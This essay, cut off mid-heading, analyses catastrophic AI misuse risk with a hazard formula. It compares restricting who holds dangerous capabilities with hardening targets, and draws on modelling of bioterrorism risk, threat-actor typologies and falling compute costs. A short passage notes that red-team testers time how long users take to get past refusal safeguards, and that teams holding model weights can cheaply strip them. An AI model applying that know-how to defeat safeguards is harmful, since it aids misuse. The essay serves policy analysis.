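# Limiting who holds dangerous AI versus hardening targets against all holders

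## Two ways to lower the same risk

General-purpose AI systems, which can write, program and answer questions across many fields, can help people do harm as well as good. A few possible harms are very large, such as an engineered epidemic or a cyberattack that shuts down a country's power grid. Governments and companies have two broad ways to reduce the risk of such catastrophes. Restriction, which many writers call nonproliferation, keeps the number of people and organisations with the dangerous capability small, for instance through export controls on advanced chips, identity checks on customers, or a decision not to publish a model. Hardening makes the harm difficult to achieve without limiting who has the capability. For example, software companies repair the flaws that attackers would use, and DNA manufacturers check what their customers order.

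This choice has already come up in biology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Suppose a later model clearly does give such help. Its developer could keep it from nearly everyone, or a government could put the same money and political effort into making sure that a novice with the model still fails. Most countries will do some of each, so they need to know where additional effort would do more good.

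### The hazard sum

Here, a capable actor is a person, group, company or state that can use AI to attempt a given catastrophic harm, and N is the number of capable actors. The attempt rate, a, is the average number of attempts each actor makes per year. It includes accidents as well as attacks, so a laboratory that accidentally lets an engineered pathogen escape counts as having made an attempt. The success probability, s, is the chance that one attempt causes the catastrophe. The hazard is the expected number of catastrophes per year, N × a × s. If 1,000 actors each make an attempt once in a hundred years on average, and one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the hazard is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.01 per year, or one catastrophe per century.

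To get from a yearly rate to the odds of surviving a longer period, cut the period into very short stretches of length dt. The chance of a catastrophe in one stretch is N·a·s·dt. Surviving the whole period means getting through every stretch in turn, so the chances of getting through multiply, and in the limit they give

P(no catastrophe in T years) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ N·a·s dt).

With a constant hazard of one per century, the chance of getting through ten years is about 90%, and through a hundred years about 37%.

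When a and s are constant, they come out of the integral, leaving N summed over time. This is the exposure, measured in actor-years. Fifty capable actors over twenty years and 1,000 over a single year both make 1,000 actor-years of exposure, so the risk is the same. The formula assumes that actors behave independently and that one failed attempt does not change the odds of the next. Both assumptions are approximations, since a failed attack may prompt defenders to close a gap or teach imitators what to try instead.

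*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the risk in much the same way, using four factors: the number of actors, the attempts per actor per year, the probability of success, and the damage from each success. For nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states, it estimates how far each factor rises when attackers use AI. The AI systems of the time raised the total risk in seven of the nine, and no single factor accounted for most of the rise across the scenarios. On these estimates, AI raises N, a and s together, which is a reason not to dismiss any of them in advance. The estimates are uncertain, however. Nine human experts estimated one scenario, language models standing in for experts supplied estimates at scale, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using the exact values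 for decisions. The human experts disagreed far more about how many actors and attempts AI would add than about success probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed one, while the number of actors has no such limit, but it does mean that N is harder to estimate than s.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, combine actors and attempts into a yearly number of attempts, then multiply it by the success probability and the harm per success. They add a multiplier for how the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's own servers counts as 1 and vetted access as less than 1. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, can count as more than 1. They chose these values as illustrations and did not measure them. Their reasons for the high open-weight figure are more useful than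 the figure itself. Users can copy the model, retrain it, remove its safeguards and build it into automated tools. Copying raises N, while automation can raise a and perhaps s. A release decision is aimed mainly at N, but it can change every term in the sum.

### Sotos's constant model

The simplest version of this calculation comes from Cooper (2013), whose *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* tries to explain why, if intelligent life is common, nobody has seen any sign of it. His answer is that every species that can build rockets also has computers good enough to reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry, and that it destroys itself soon afterwards, when one individual uses that knowledge to design a pathogen that kills everyone. Because one person is enough, the outcome depends on how many people are able to try.

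John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, turned that thought into a formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019), which he first circulated in 2017 and revised in 2018. He supposes that E entities each have the same fixed probability P of ending civilisation in any given year. The chance that civilisation is still standing after y years is then

C(y) = (1 − P)^(E·y).

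His E is N in the notation above, and his P is a × s, the chance that a given actor makes an attempt and succeeds within the year. For small P, the logarithm of 1 − P is very nearly −P (the error is about 5% at P = 0.1 and smaller for smaller P), so the formula becomes exp(−E·P·y), which is the hazard sum with constant values. Setting this equal to one half and solving for y gives a median survival time of ln 2/(E·P), or about 0.7/(E·P). The chance of survival halves with each median survival time that passes. After 80 of them, about one civilisation in 10²⁴ is left, which is how Sotos explains why we have detected no others.

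Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, estimates that roughly 180,000 people wrote five or more scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a civilisation-ending plague, the hazard would be 0.18 per year and the median survival time 3.8 years. If the attempt also required a billion dollars for staff and equipment, the number of potential actors would fall to the some 2,755 people and families who had that much in 2021. At the same one-in-a-million chance each, the median survival time would be 251 years. In both cases the median is reached after a little under 700,000 actor-years of exposure, which the larger group accumulates about 65 times as fast.

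The arithmetic behind these figures is sound, but the inputs are guesses. Someone who has written five papers on genetic techniques may not be able to make such a pathogen, and Sotos offers the count only as a proxy. The one in a million is a round number he picked, and he thinks it is probably too low for people who really do know how. As a rough check, at a hazard of 0.18 per year, the chance of getting from the end of 2015, when his count stops, to October 2026 without a collapse would have been about one in seven. This suggests, but does not prove, that the pair of inputs behind the 3.8 years is too pessimistic. Even if the inputs are wrong, median survival still falls in proportion as either the number of actors or the danger from each one rises.

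### Why the sum does not choose between them

If a licensing scheme left only 90,000 of the 180,000 actors with the capability, the hazard would fall from 0.18 to 0.09 and the median would rise to 7.7 years. If all 180,000 kept it but a new defence halved the chance that any attempt succeeds, the hazard and median would be the same as under the licensing scheme. Doing both would raise the median to 15.4 years. Halving N and halving s have exactly the same effect as long as the values stay constant and the excluded actors are neither more nor less dangerous than those who remain.

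The product therefore can't settle the choice between restriction and hardening. That choice depends on what a halving would sacrifice, whether anyone can achieve it, and how long it lasts. A government that halved the number of trained geneticists would wreck its own medicine, whereas a country whose dangerous capability sits in three companies can keep N small with little sacrifice. Hardening varies just as much. Some defences need only funding because engineers already know how to build them, while others require an invention. Duration matters because the integral adds up the hazard of every year. A control that halves N for two years and then fails halves the hazard for only those two years, and if N is growing, they may be the years that mattered least.

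In practice, the two terms can also affect each other. A model that knows virology could help a bioterrorist, but *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that removing the knowledge may also hinder students and the scientists who fight disease. If restriction slows the people who build defences, some of the risk reduction from N is lost through s. Hardening a target can in turn reduce the number of attacks, because attackers who see that it has become hard to damage may not try.

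A common piece of advice is to spread the effort. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) considers three successive layers of protection (preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and surviving it if it does) and concludes that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three. The same advice is sensible for N and s, but it doesn't follow just from multiplying them. If every halving of N cost a million dollars and every halving of s cost two million, however many halvings came before, the whole budget should go to N. Spreading the budget is better when each further halving of the same term costs more than the last. This assumption about costs is plausible for most protective measures, since people tend to do the easy things first.

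In the constant model, keeping the capability from one more person reduces the hazard by the same amount however widely it has already spread, as long as a and s stay constant. Measuring the effect in survival time can obscure this. Sotos's 2021 essay argues that a hostile superintelligence would add little danger to a world where many humans could already end civilisation. He finds that with 3,000 capable actors, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so, the 3,001st shortens the median survival time by 28 days. With 30,000, one more shortens it by less than seven hours. The extra actor adds the same one-in-a-million annual hazard in both cases, but the loss in days is smaller in the second because the median survival time is only 23 years, compared with 231 in the first.

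Sotos contrasts strategies that limit N with strategies that limit P, rather than separating N from s. He counts work against the dangerous technologies themselves as reducing N, and social change that makes people less likely to set off a catastrophe as reducing P. This is consistent, because his N includes only people who are able to end civilisation. A defence that defeats someone's best attempt therefore removes that person from N. But this puts vaccines and export controls in the same category, though they work differently. An export control has to hold against each new person who might acquire the capability, while a vaccine works against people who already have it, including those no intelligence service has noticed. Many defences are also partial. One that cuts the chance of success from one in ten to one in a hundred leaves everyone able to try but still removes nine tenths of the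 hazard. Treating s separately keeps these differences visible.

### Acting on the AI or on the world around it

Bernardi and colleagues sort measures against AI harm by where they act in a chain of events: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to further damage. Capability-modifying measures act on the first two steps, changing what AI can do or who can get it. Adaptive measures take the capability and its spread as given and reduce the resulting harm by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against it or remedying its effects. Bernardi and colleagues compare this distinction to the one in climate policy between cutting emissions and adjusting to the warming that happens anyway.

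Restricting who holds dangerous AI is a capability-modifying measure. Hardening targets is the part of adaptation that lowers s, while other adaptation measures affect other terms.

| Measure | Acts on | What it mainly lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips | the AI, through its inputs | N |
| Release to vetted users only | the AI | N |
| Training a model to refuse dangerous requests | the AI | N, and a among users who could get past the refusals |
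| Screening of DNA orders | the world around it | s |
| Repair of software flaws | the world around it | s |
| Threat of punishment | the world around it | a |
| Compensation and rebuilding | the world around it | damage per catastrophe |

A refusal can stop an attack in progress, as a defence does, but it is a property of the model and protects nobody against a different model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer might assess the value of refusals. Testers measure how long a user has to spend looking for a gap in the safeguards, and the developer then estimates how many novices would still think the effort worthwhile. A refusal lowers N when a user cannot get past it, because that user is not a capable actor, while a user who could get past it after weeks of work but gives up remains capable and attempts less often. Both effects depend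 on the safeguard staying in place, and Bernardi and colleagues note that small teams with access to a model's parameters can often remove it cheaply.

DNA screening counts as hardening, even though it works by controlling access. A company that makes DNA to order checks the requested sequence, and often the customer, before shipping. One could fairly call this restriction, but it restricts a material rather than the AI. A customer the company turns down can still use the model to plan an attack, but the attempt fails without the DNA, whichever model helped plan it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains*, a 2026 paper, places screening under societal resilience for a similar reason, as an added layer of defence against biological threats that AI makes worse. An identity check on people who rent computing power to train models may involve similar paperwork, but it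 counts as restriction because it decides who gets the AI.

Deterrence does not change N and, in its usual form, does not change s either. If a state can trace attackers and credibly threatens to punish them, the same people hold the same capability and face the same defences, but fewer of them try. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, as distinct from deterrence by denial, which makes the act harder to carry out. Denial can lower s directly, and it also lowers a when would-be attackers lose hope of success. Punishment has a less certain effect on accidents. The prospect of blame makes people more careful, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that it also gives them a motive to hide what went wrong, which can make a risk worse.

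Recovery reduces the damage from a catastrophe after it happens. It is not part of the hazard, which measures how often catastrophes happen, not how large they are. Whether a measure is recovery or defence depends on which event is being counted. Backup generators in hospitals don't stop a cyberattack from taking down the power grid, so if the catastrophe is the blackout, they only reduce the damage. If the catastrophe is mass death, the same generators may prevent it, so they lower s. Comparing measures therefore requires choosing one event and using it throughout.

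Policy documents rarely make this distinction so precisely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls resilience necessary "particularly when prevention is difficult", and uses the term to cover work on supply chains upstream of an incident, responses downstream of it, and public education about AI-generated scams. A government could follow that advice fully without spending anything on lowering s.

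## Which actors carry the risk

The product N × a × s treats every capable actor as an average one. Written out in full, the hazard has one term for each actor:

hazard = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + a_N·s_N.

Removing an actor reduces the total hazard only by that actor's contribution. Suppose 1,000 people could attempt an attack, and ten of them account for 90% of the hazard. A licensing scheme that turns away the other 990 cuts the number of potential attackers, N, by 99% but reduces the hazard by only 10%. Stopping the ten would reduce the hazard by 90%, even though N would fall by just 1%.

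Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates how unequally people might contribute to the risk that an individual, or a group of up to five, engineers a virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He counts about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, supposes that 20% of them could make such a virus, and puts each one's chance of trying in a given year at about 0.3 in a million. For a remaining group of some 200 million people, the figures are 0.1% and 0.01 in a million. On these numbers, the average biologist adds thousands of times as much risk as the average member of the larger group. The inputs are judgements. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed them and arrived at similar medians, all with wide ranges. Even if the numbers are right, a government would find them hard to act on, because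 the same biologists develop vaccines and almost none of them would ever try to start an epidemic.

### Typologies of threat actors

Most classifications sort possible attackers by their skills and resources. Righetti describes five classes in biology. The lowest two are individuals or very small groups with between $10,000 and $1 million to spend. People in one of these classes have at most an undergraduate degree, while those in the other have relevant doctorates. The top three classes are organisations, ranging from a group with up to tens of PhDs and $100 million to a world-class team with up to $10 billion, probably working for a state. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reviews similar classifications outside biology. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, sorts people who might steal an AI model into five tiers, from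 amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions. STIX, a standard format that security teams use to exchange intelligence, has twelve types of actor, such as criminal and terrorist, and seven levels of sophistication.

Zhang proposes six attributes for describing any actor: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money, and time. All six help to estimate *s*. None of them measures how much the actor wants to cause harm, so even a complete profile does little to help estimate *a*.

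AI developers rarely give this much detail. Zhang surveyed the published safety policies of twelve companies in April 2026. Magic's policy describes the attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Other policies mention "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker. This detail matters for decisions about restriction because a developer who tests a model on undergraduates learns whether releasing it would add many weak actors to N, but little about how much it would help a funded team.

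### Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain

Weak actors usually fail, but they far outnumber powerful actors, who often succeed. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple model to find out which group is more likely to cause a biological attack. They treat an attack as a chain of steps from intent to the biological event, and the actor must complete every step. The chance of completing a step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for the weakest actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off for the strongest. Power itself follows a power law, so the number of actors falls sharply as power rises.

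The steps are independent, so an actor who passes each of k equally difficult steps with probability p completes them all with probability pᵏ. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing each step, ten powerful actors each have a 90% chance, and everyone tries once.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, 10,000 weak actors | Expected successes, 10 powerful actors |
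|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.3 |

Nearly every success comes from the ten powerful actors when an attack takes six steps, but more than nine in ten come from the weak actors when it takes two. Sandberg and Nelson find the same pattern with their full distribution of actors. If an attack happens, the perpetrator is probably a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of necessary steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators. They also find that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits what actors can achieve the most.

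Keeping AI from the general public is worth more when the chain is short. In the six-step case, stopping all 10,000 weak actors would prevent 0.01 successes and leave 5.3. To matter, a restriction would have to reach the ten powerful actors, which may include states that can build or steal AI they can't buy. In the two-step case, stopping the weak actors would prevent 100 of 108 successes. A published model that helps amateurs through several steps has roughly the effect of shortening the chain for them, so it can turn them from a negligible source of risk into the main one.

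*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* makes a similar distinction for research findings. If the likely misusers are few and sophisticated, scientists can share a dangerous fact that is easy to discover, since those misusers probably know it or will find it anyway. But the paper warns that publicising even such a fact can be risky when misusers are many and unsophisticated.

Hardening does not lower s equally for everyone either. One extra step of the same difficulty cuts weak actors' successes by 90% and powerful actors' by 10%. Adding such a step is therefore a very good defence when the chain is short, but a poor one when it is already long. A defence that looks strong in a trial against amateurs may barely slow a state. Lowering the risk from powerful actors requires an obstacle that is difficult even for a well-funded team.

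### Montague's objection

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step in developing an engineered biological agent that could cause a global catastrophe is so much harder than the others that it rules out weak actors altogether. Such an agent must spread by itself over large areas and be new enough that defenders don't already know how to respond. Developing one, like developing any technology, takes repeated rounds of design, building, testing and learning.

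Testing is the obstacle, because whether an organism spreads depends mostly on the hosts and surroundings it meets, which are far more complex than the organism. Its designer therefore cannot calculate how it will spread and has to test every version under realistic conditions. Montague estimates that this is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times as hard as the earlier steps. He expects AI to make little difference here, because the designer lacks data about the environment, which greater intelligence cannot replace.

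If Montague is right, only well-funded groups that intend harm can cause this kind of catastrophe. Controls on the tools of biotechnology, including the screening of DNA orders, would then achieve little, since anyone who can pay for the testing can also get around them. Montague would rather have intelligence services look for the large traces that such a programme leaves. He thinks the most likely culprits are organisations big enough to fund the work and hostile enough to want it, like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that pursued biological weapons in the 1990s.

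Montague presents this as a correction of Sandberg and Nelson, who he says argued that weak actors together pose most of the danger. Their main result is nearly the opposite, and they also make the point about the hardest step. The two papers therefore agree about who is dangerous when the chain is difficult. They disagree about whether technology can make the chain easy enough for weak actors. Montague denies that it can for agents that are both new and able to spread.

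Montague estimates the difficulty by arguing from general principles, and he offers his whole model as a substitute for missing data. Righetti interviewed biology and biosecurity experts, many of whom saw no single technical step that blocks every attempt. They described several imperfect barriers, each with different gaps. The two disagree partly because they are considering different events. Righetti counts any epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths and includes known viruses. Montague sets known agents aside because defenders understand them better, which he thinks makes them less dangerous, though not harmless. Weak actors may be irrelevant to the risk of a worldwide catastrophe from a new organism but still able to cause a terrible epidemic with a known one.

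Righetti expects AI to change who carries the risk of that smaller event. In his main scenario, an AI system enables an extra 10% of science graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza and helps with planning an attack. Without countermeasures, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to about 1%. His estimates, multiplied out for each group, imply that the biology PhDs' contribution to this risk doubles while the science graduates' contribution grows 22-fold. Keeping such a system from graduates outside biology would prevent most of the increase, even though each of them is less dangerous than a biologist. The section on biological attack covers how much real models help novices.

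### Motive and the apocalyptic residual

For a catastrophe to happen, someone must be able to cause it and must also try. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a world with different physics, where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other scientists would discover the method. Banning the materials would fail because they are everywhere. It is also unclear whether any defence could protect a city. He concludes that many cities would be destroyed.

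Bostrom argues that in any large population, a few people would commit even the most destructive act, out of hatred, revenge, delusion, a plan for extortion or a wish to see what happens. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for those who would act in ways that destroy civilisation, even if they would suffer badly for it. If one actor in a million belongs to this group, a capability that only nine states hold will almost certainly not reach any of its members, while one open to 100 million people will reach about 100 of them. In the hazard sum, the total for his example is enormous almost entirely because N is large, since a is tiny for the average person. Bostrom would respond with much stronger preventive policing and global governance.

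Powerful actors are also dangerous because a state can have an ordinary incentive to do something that could destroy civilisation, even though few rulers want that outcome. Bostrom gives the example of a nuclear balance in which whoever strikes first survives. Each side would be tempted to attack out of fear of the other, so having only two nuclear powers would not make this much safer. The same incentive acts on both sides at once, so the assumption that actors behave independently also fails.

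In biology, by contrast, states have mostly had reason to hold back. Montague observes that they broadly avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to make war. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, there is no evidence that a state weapons programme has directly tried to make something that would threaten human survival, although deterrence could give states a reason to try in less stable times. So a powerful actor can have a high s and a very low a, unless its laboratories are prone to accidents.

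People disagree about how far destructive power has spread to small actors. In a 2018 blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs or hacking. He quotes Sandberg, who had compared the theoretical lethality of weapons per dollar, found an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon about equal, and reported no strong trend in the damage small actors can do. The heavier weapons need large support teams, which fits the risk chain. This is a good reason not to assume that the residual has been gaining power for centuries. It is weaker evidence about AI, which, unlike those weapons, could teach an untrained person how to build and use a weapon.

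### One catastrophe or many

Even an attack that is difficult to carry out can threaten civilisation if it is destructive enough. Bostrom compares two technologies that each require five semi-skilled people to work for a year. If the result is one small nuclear device, most cities would probably escape. If the result is a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he expects civilisation to fall within a few years, because one success anywhere is enough. Very easy attacks of moderate size can do as much damage in total, because there would be hundreds of them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population or a halving of world output for more than a decade, however many incidents it takes.

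A terminal catastrophe can happen only once, so the relevant measure is the chance that it never happens. For repeatable harms, such as blackouts or limited epidemics, the relevant measures are the expected number of events and the damage from each. The distinction matters when actors differ, or when nobody knows how dangerous they are.

In Sotos's formula, every actor has the same yearly chance, P, of ending civilisation. If 1,000 actors each have a one-in-a-thousand chance, the chance of surviving the year is 36.8%. If ten of them instead have a one-in-ten chance and the other 990 have none, the average P is unchanged but survival falls to 34.9%. In the extreme case, where one actor is certain to end civilisation and the others have no chance of doing so, the average is still one in a thousand but survival is zero. Known differences between actors therefore lower survival, though only slightly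 unless some individual's P is large.

Uncertainty about a P that all actors share has the opposite effect. Take 1,000 actor-years of exposure, and suppose that P is equally likely to be 0.0001, because the attack is very difficult, or 0.01, because it is fairly easy. In the difficult case, the chance of survival is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. In the easy case it is practically zero, so the average is about 45%. Averaging the two values of P first, to get 0.00505, would give a survival chance of only 0.6%. The average over cases is higher because once P is large enough to make disaster nearly certain, raising it further barely lowers the chance of survival.

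This uncertainty also reduces the benefit of a modest measure. Halving the exposure, or halving P through better defences, raises the chance of survival from 45% to 48%. If P were known to be 0.00505, the same halving would raise survival from 0.6% to 8%. The gain is smaller under uncertainty because survival was already likely in the difficult case and remains very unlikely in the easy one. Raising the chance of survival in the easy case to 90% would take a hundredfold reduction in exposure, in P, or in the two combined.

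None of this applies to repeatable harm. The expected number of events in the example is 0.1 if P is low and 10 if P is high, which averages 5.05, the same number the mean P gives. Halving either N or s halves the expected number of events, whatever P is. Partial measures are therefore a safer choice against blackouts than against extinction. A government facing a terminal harm of unknown difficulty gets more from measures that could reduce the risk by orders of magnitude, even if they are less certain to work.

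### Correlated attempts and copycats

Attempts can also succeed or fail together. Suppose ten people each have a 10% chance of success. If they act independently, the chance that all fail is 35%. If they all follow the same plan, perhaps from the same AI model, and it works for everyone or for no one, the chance that all fail is 90%. The expected number of successes is one in both cases. When the harm is terminal, the shared plan is safer because it is less likely to produce any success, and a defender who finds its flaw stops all ten attempts. When the harm is repeatable, the shared plan does not reduce the expected number of successes, and it can lead to ten simultaneous attacks, which could overwhelm hospitals or repair crews that would have coped with one.

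Copycats add attempts that would not otherwise have happened. If each attempt, original or copied, inspires c more on average, and c is below one, an original attempt leads to an expected total of 1 + c + c² + … = 1/(1 − c) attempts, including itself. At c = 0.5 the total is two, so copycats double the expected number of repeatable harms. A terminal catastrophe leaves nobody to imitate it, so copycats add to the risk of one only by imitating failed or smaller attacks.

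Whether the risk of copycats favours restriction or hardening depends on whether they imitate any attempt or only successful ones. If news of any attempt can inspire them, restriction has an advantage because it prevents the attempt, whereas hardening makes the attempt fail but still leaves an example to copy. If only successes attract imitators, hardening prevents the imitations too. Bostrom suggests that after one attack with an easy nuclear weapon, the act would become a "culturally salient affordance", something everyone knows a person can do. He is describing a successful attack and gives no measurements, so it remains unclear how large the copycat effect is and how much of it comes from failed attempts.

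## What falling costs do to each approach

The calculations so far have mostly kept the number of capable actors, N, constant, which suits a technology whose price stays the same. But training an AI system to a given standard gets cheaper every year, so many more people will later be able to afford what only a few companies can afford today. When N grows by itself, halving N or the success probability s helps much less than it did in Sotos's model, which keeps N constant.

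### Access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use two functions to relate a developer's spending to AI performance. The hardware function gives the number of computing operations that i dollars buys, b = f_h(i). The algorithm function gives the performance of a model trained with those operations, p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions improve over time, because chips deliver more operations per dollar and researchers find training methods that need fewer operations. Training one image classifier cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

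A given level of AI performance costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys a better model each year, which they call the performance effect. They illustrate both with a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first none of them can train a model with some capability X. The large developer becomes able to first, then the company, and finally the individual. By then the large developer has lost its monopoly on X but is still ahead, because it has moved on to much better models.

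Whether the access effect matters depends on what a policy is trying to control. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner separates frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. With a frontier target, a government wants to control or watch whatever the best systems are at the time. With a fixed-capability target, it wants to keep people from getting AI with a particular ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. The performance effect keeps frontier systems expensive, so few organisations will have them in any year, while the access effect makes a fixed capability cheaper. Most dangers of misuse come from fixed capabilities, because a model that can help a novice engineer smallpox is no less dangerous when a better model appears elsewhere.

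Toner illustrates the difficulty by imagining that progress in nuclear technology kept reducing the amount of uranium a small nuclear weapon needs, and how far the uranium has to be enriched. At first, inspectors could watch large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Later they would have to watch smaller and smaller quantities, until they were investigating anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective. Real nuclear technology has not developed like this, which is one reason nuclear controls are a poor guide to controls on AI.

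*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) shows the same contrast in its forecast of how many AI models will pass various thresholds of training compute, the total computation used to train a model. The number of models above any fixed threshold grows at an accelerating rate up to 2028, while the number above a threshold that moves with the largest model stays roughly stable. About seven models a year come within half an order of magnitude of the largest, and about 15 within a full order of magnitude, though both estimates have wide ranges. The forecast does not count the people who can use these models. As algorithms improve, a given capability requires less compute, so the number of models with that capability should grow faster than the number above a fixed compute threshold.

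Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone trains their own models, has the same algorithms and keeps the same budget, then relax each assumption in turn. Leading developers keep many of their algorithms secret, which slows the fall in cost for everyone else. They also spend more each year, so they reach a dangerous capability sooner, while an individual on a fixed budget still has to wait for the price to fall. Both lengthen the delay between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread. Publishing or stealing a model's parameters ends that delay at once, because a newcomer then pays only to run the model. The access effect therefore doesn't depend on anyone publishing or losing a dangerous model.

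### From falling costs to a growing number of actors

Pilz and colleagues do not work out how many actors each fall in cost adds. A rough calculation needs one more ingredient, which is how budgets are distributed. Suppose that they follow a power law, so the number of people and organisations able to spend at least c dollars is

N(c) = K·c^(−α),

where K sets the overall scale and the exponent α sets how quickly the number rises as the price drops. If the cost of a capability falls by a factor f each year, N grows by a factor of f^α each year. With a tenfold yearly fall in cost, N grows tenfold a year at α = 1 and about 3.2-fold at α = 0.5. In continuous terms, N grows as e^(rt), with r = α·ln f.

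Nobody has measured α for the budgets people would spend on an attack, but company sizes offer a rough guide. *Do Pareto-Zipf and Gibrat laws hold true?* finds exponents of 0.89 for the total assets of large French firms, 0.90 for their sales and 0.995 for the number of employees in British firms. *Zipf's law in the distribution of Brazilian firm size* (2024) cites studies with exponents near one for several other countries, although in one test more complicated curves fit the revenues of Brazilian firms better. For the wealth of business owners, *Statistical Mechanics of Household Income and Wealth* (2026) derives an exponent of about 1.3. If costs fall tenfold a year, exponents from 0.89 to 1.3 would make N grow between about eightfold and twentyfold a year.

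An exponent near one is thus a reasonable starting point for organisations, but only over a limited range. The French and British data fit a power law across a nearly thousandfold range of firm sizes. A cost that falls tenfold a year would cross that range in about three years. After that, the people gaining access would be ordinary households, whose budgets may not follow the same curve. If an attack requires rare laboratory skills as well as money, cheaper AI adds fewer capable actors than the formula would give, unless the AI can supply those skills too.

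The exponent does not affect how long a price increase delays buyers. Suppose that a tax or an export control doubles the cost of the computing power someone needs, and keeps it doubled. If costs fall tenfold a year, the fall offsets the increase in log₁₀ 2 years, or about 3.6 months, so each potential buyer gets the capability that much later than they would have without the control. Even a control that raised the price tenfold would delay each buyer by only one year. If costs fell by just 10% a year, the doubled price would delay them by about six and a half years.

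### Survival when the number of actors grows

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos calculates how growth in the number of actors, N, affects survival. In his model with constant N, N₀ actors accumulate N₀·y actor-years of exposure in y years. The chance of survival falls to one half at N₀·M actor-years, where M is the median survival time in that model.

If N instead grows as N₀e^(rt), exposure after y years is

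∫₀^y N₀e^(rt) dt = N₀(e^(ry) − 1)/r.

The median comes when this total reaches the same N₀·M. Cancelling N₀ and solving for y gives

median = ln(1 + rM)/r.

A median of M = 600 years corresponds to 1,000 actors, each with a chance of about 1.2 in a million per year. Sotos reads from his chart that growth of 1% a year shortens the median to approximately 190 years, and the formula gives 195. The results for the other growth rates in the table and for a halving come from extending his formula, not from his paper.

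| Growth of N | Median survival (years) | Median after a one-off halving of N or s | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 1,200 | 600 |
| 1% a year | 194.6 | 256.5 | 61.9 |
| Doubles every year | 8.7 | 9.7 | 1.0 |
| Grows tenfold every year | 3.1 | 3.4 | 0.3 |

Halving either N or s once doubles M. When M is large compared with the time N takes to double, this adds about one doubling time, or ln 2/r years, to the median. If half the actors disappear but the rest keep multiplying at the old rate, their number returns to its old level one doubling time later. If s halves instead, growth in the number of actors restores the old hazard in the same time. If N doubles every year, even a thousandfold reduction in N or s adds only about ten years to the median.

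Slowing the growth of N has a much larger effect. If N doubled every two years instead of every year, the median in this example would rise from 8.7 to 15.4 years. If N kept doubling every year, a government would need a one-off cut of about 105-fold in the starting hazard to achieve the same rise. Measures that slow the spread, such as keeping efficient training methods secret, may therefore do more than measures that remove a fixed share of the actors, provided the slower growth lasts.

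Fast growth in N also changes how the risk is spread over time. If N is constant and the median time to catastrophe is 600 years, the chance of catastrophe reaches 5% after about 44 years. If N doubles every year, the chance reaches 5% after about five years and 82% after ten. Five years without a catastrophe would then be little evidence that the next five would be safe, and a government that waited for clear signs of danger would have little time left to act once it saw them.

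Sotos warns that unlimited exponential growth soon stops making sense, and his chart marks the point at which N has grown a millionfold. At the short medians in the table, N has grown far less, by a factor of 1 + rM, which is about 417 with yearly doubling and about 1,380 with tenfold growth. If N starts at 1,000 actors, it reaches roughly 417,000 or 1.4 million, so the calculation makes sense as long as that many people could become capable actors.

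### Holding the number down or shifting its path

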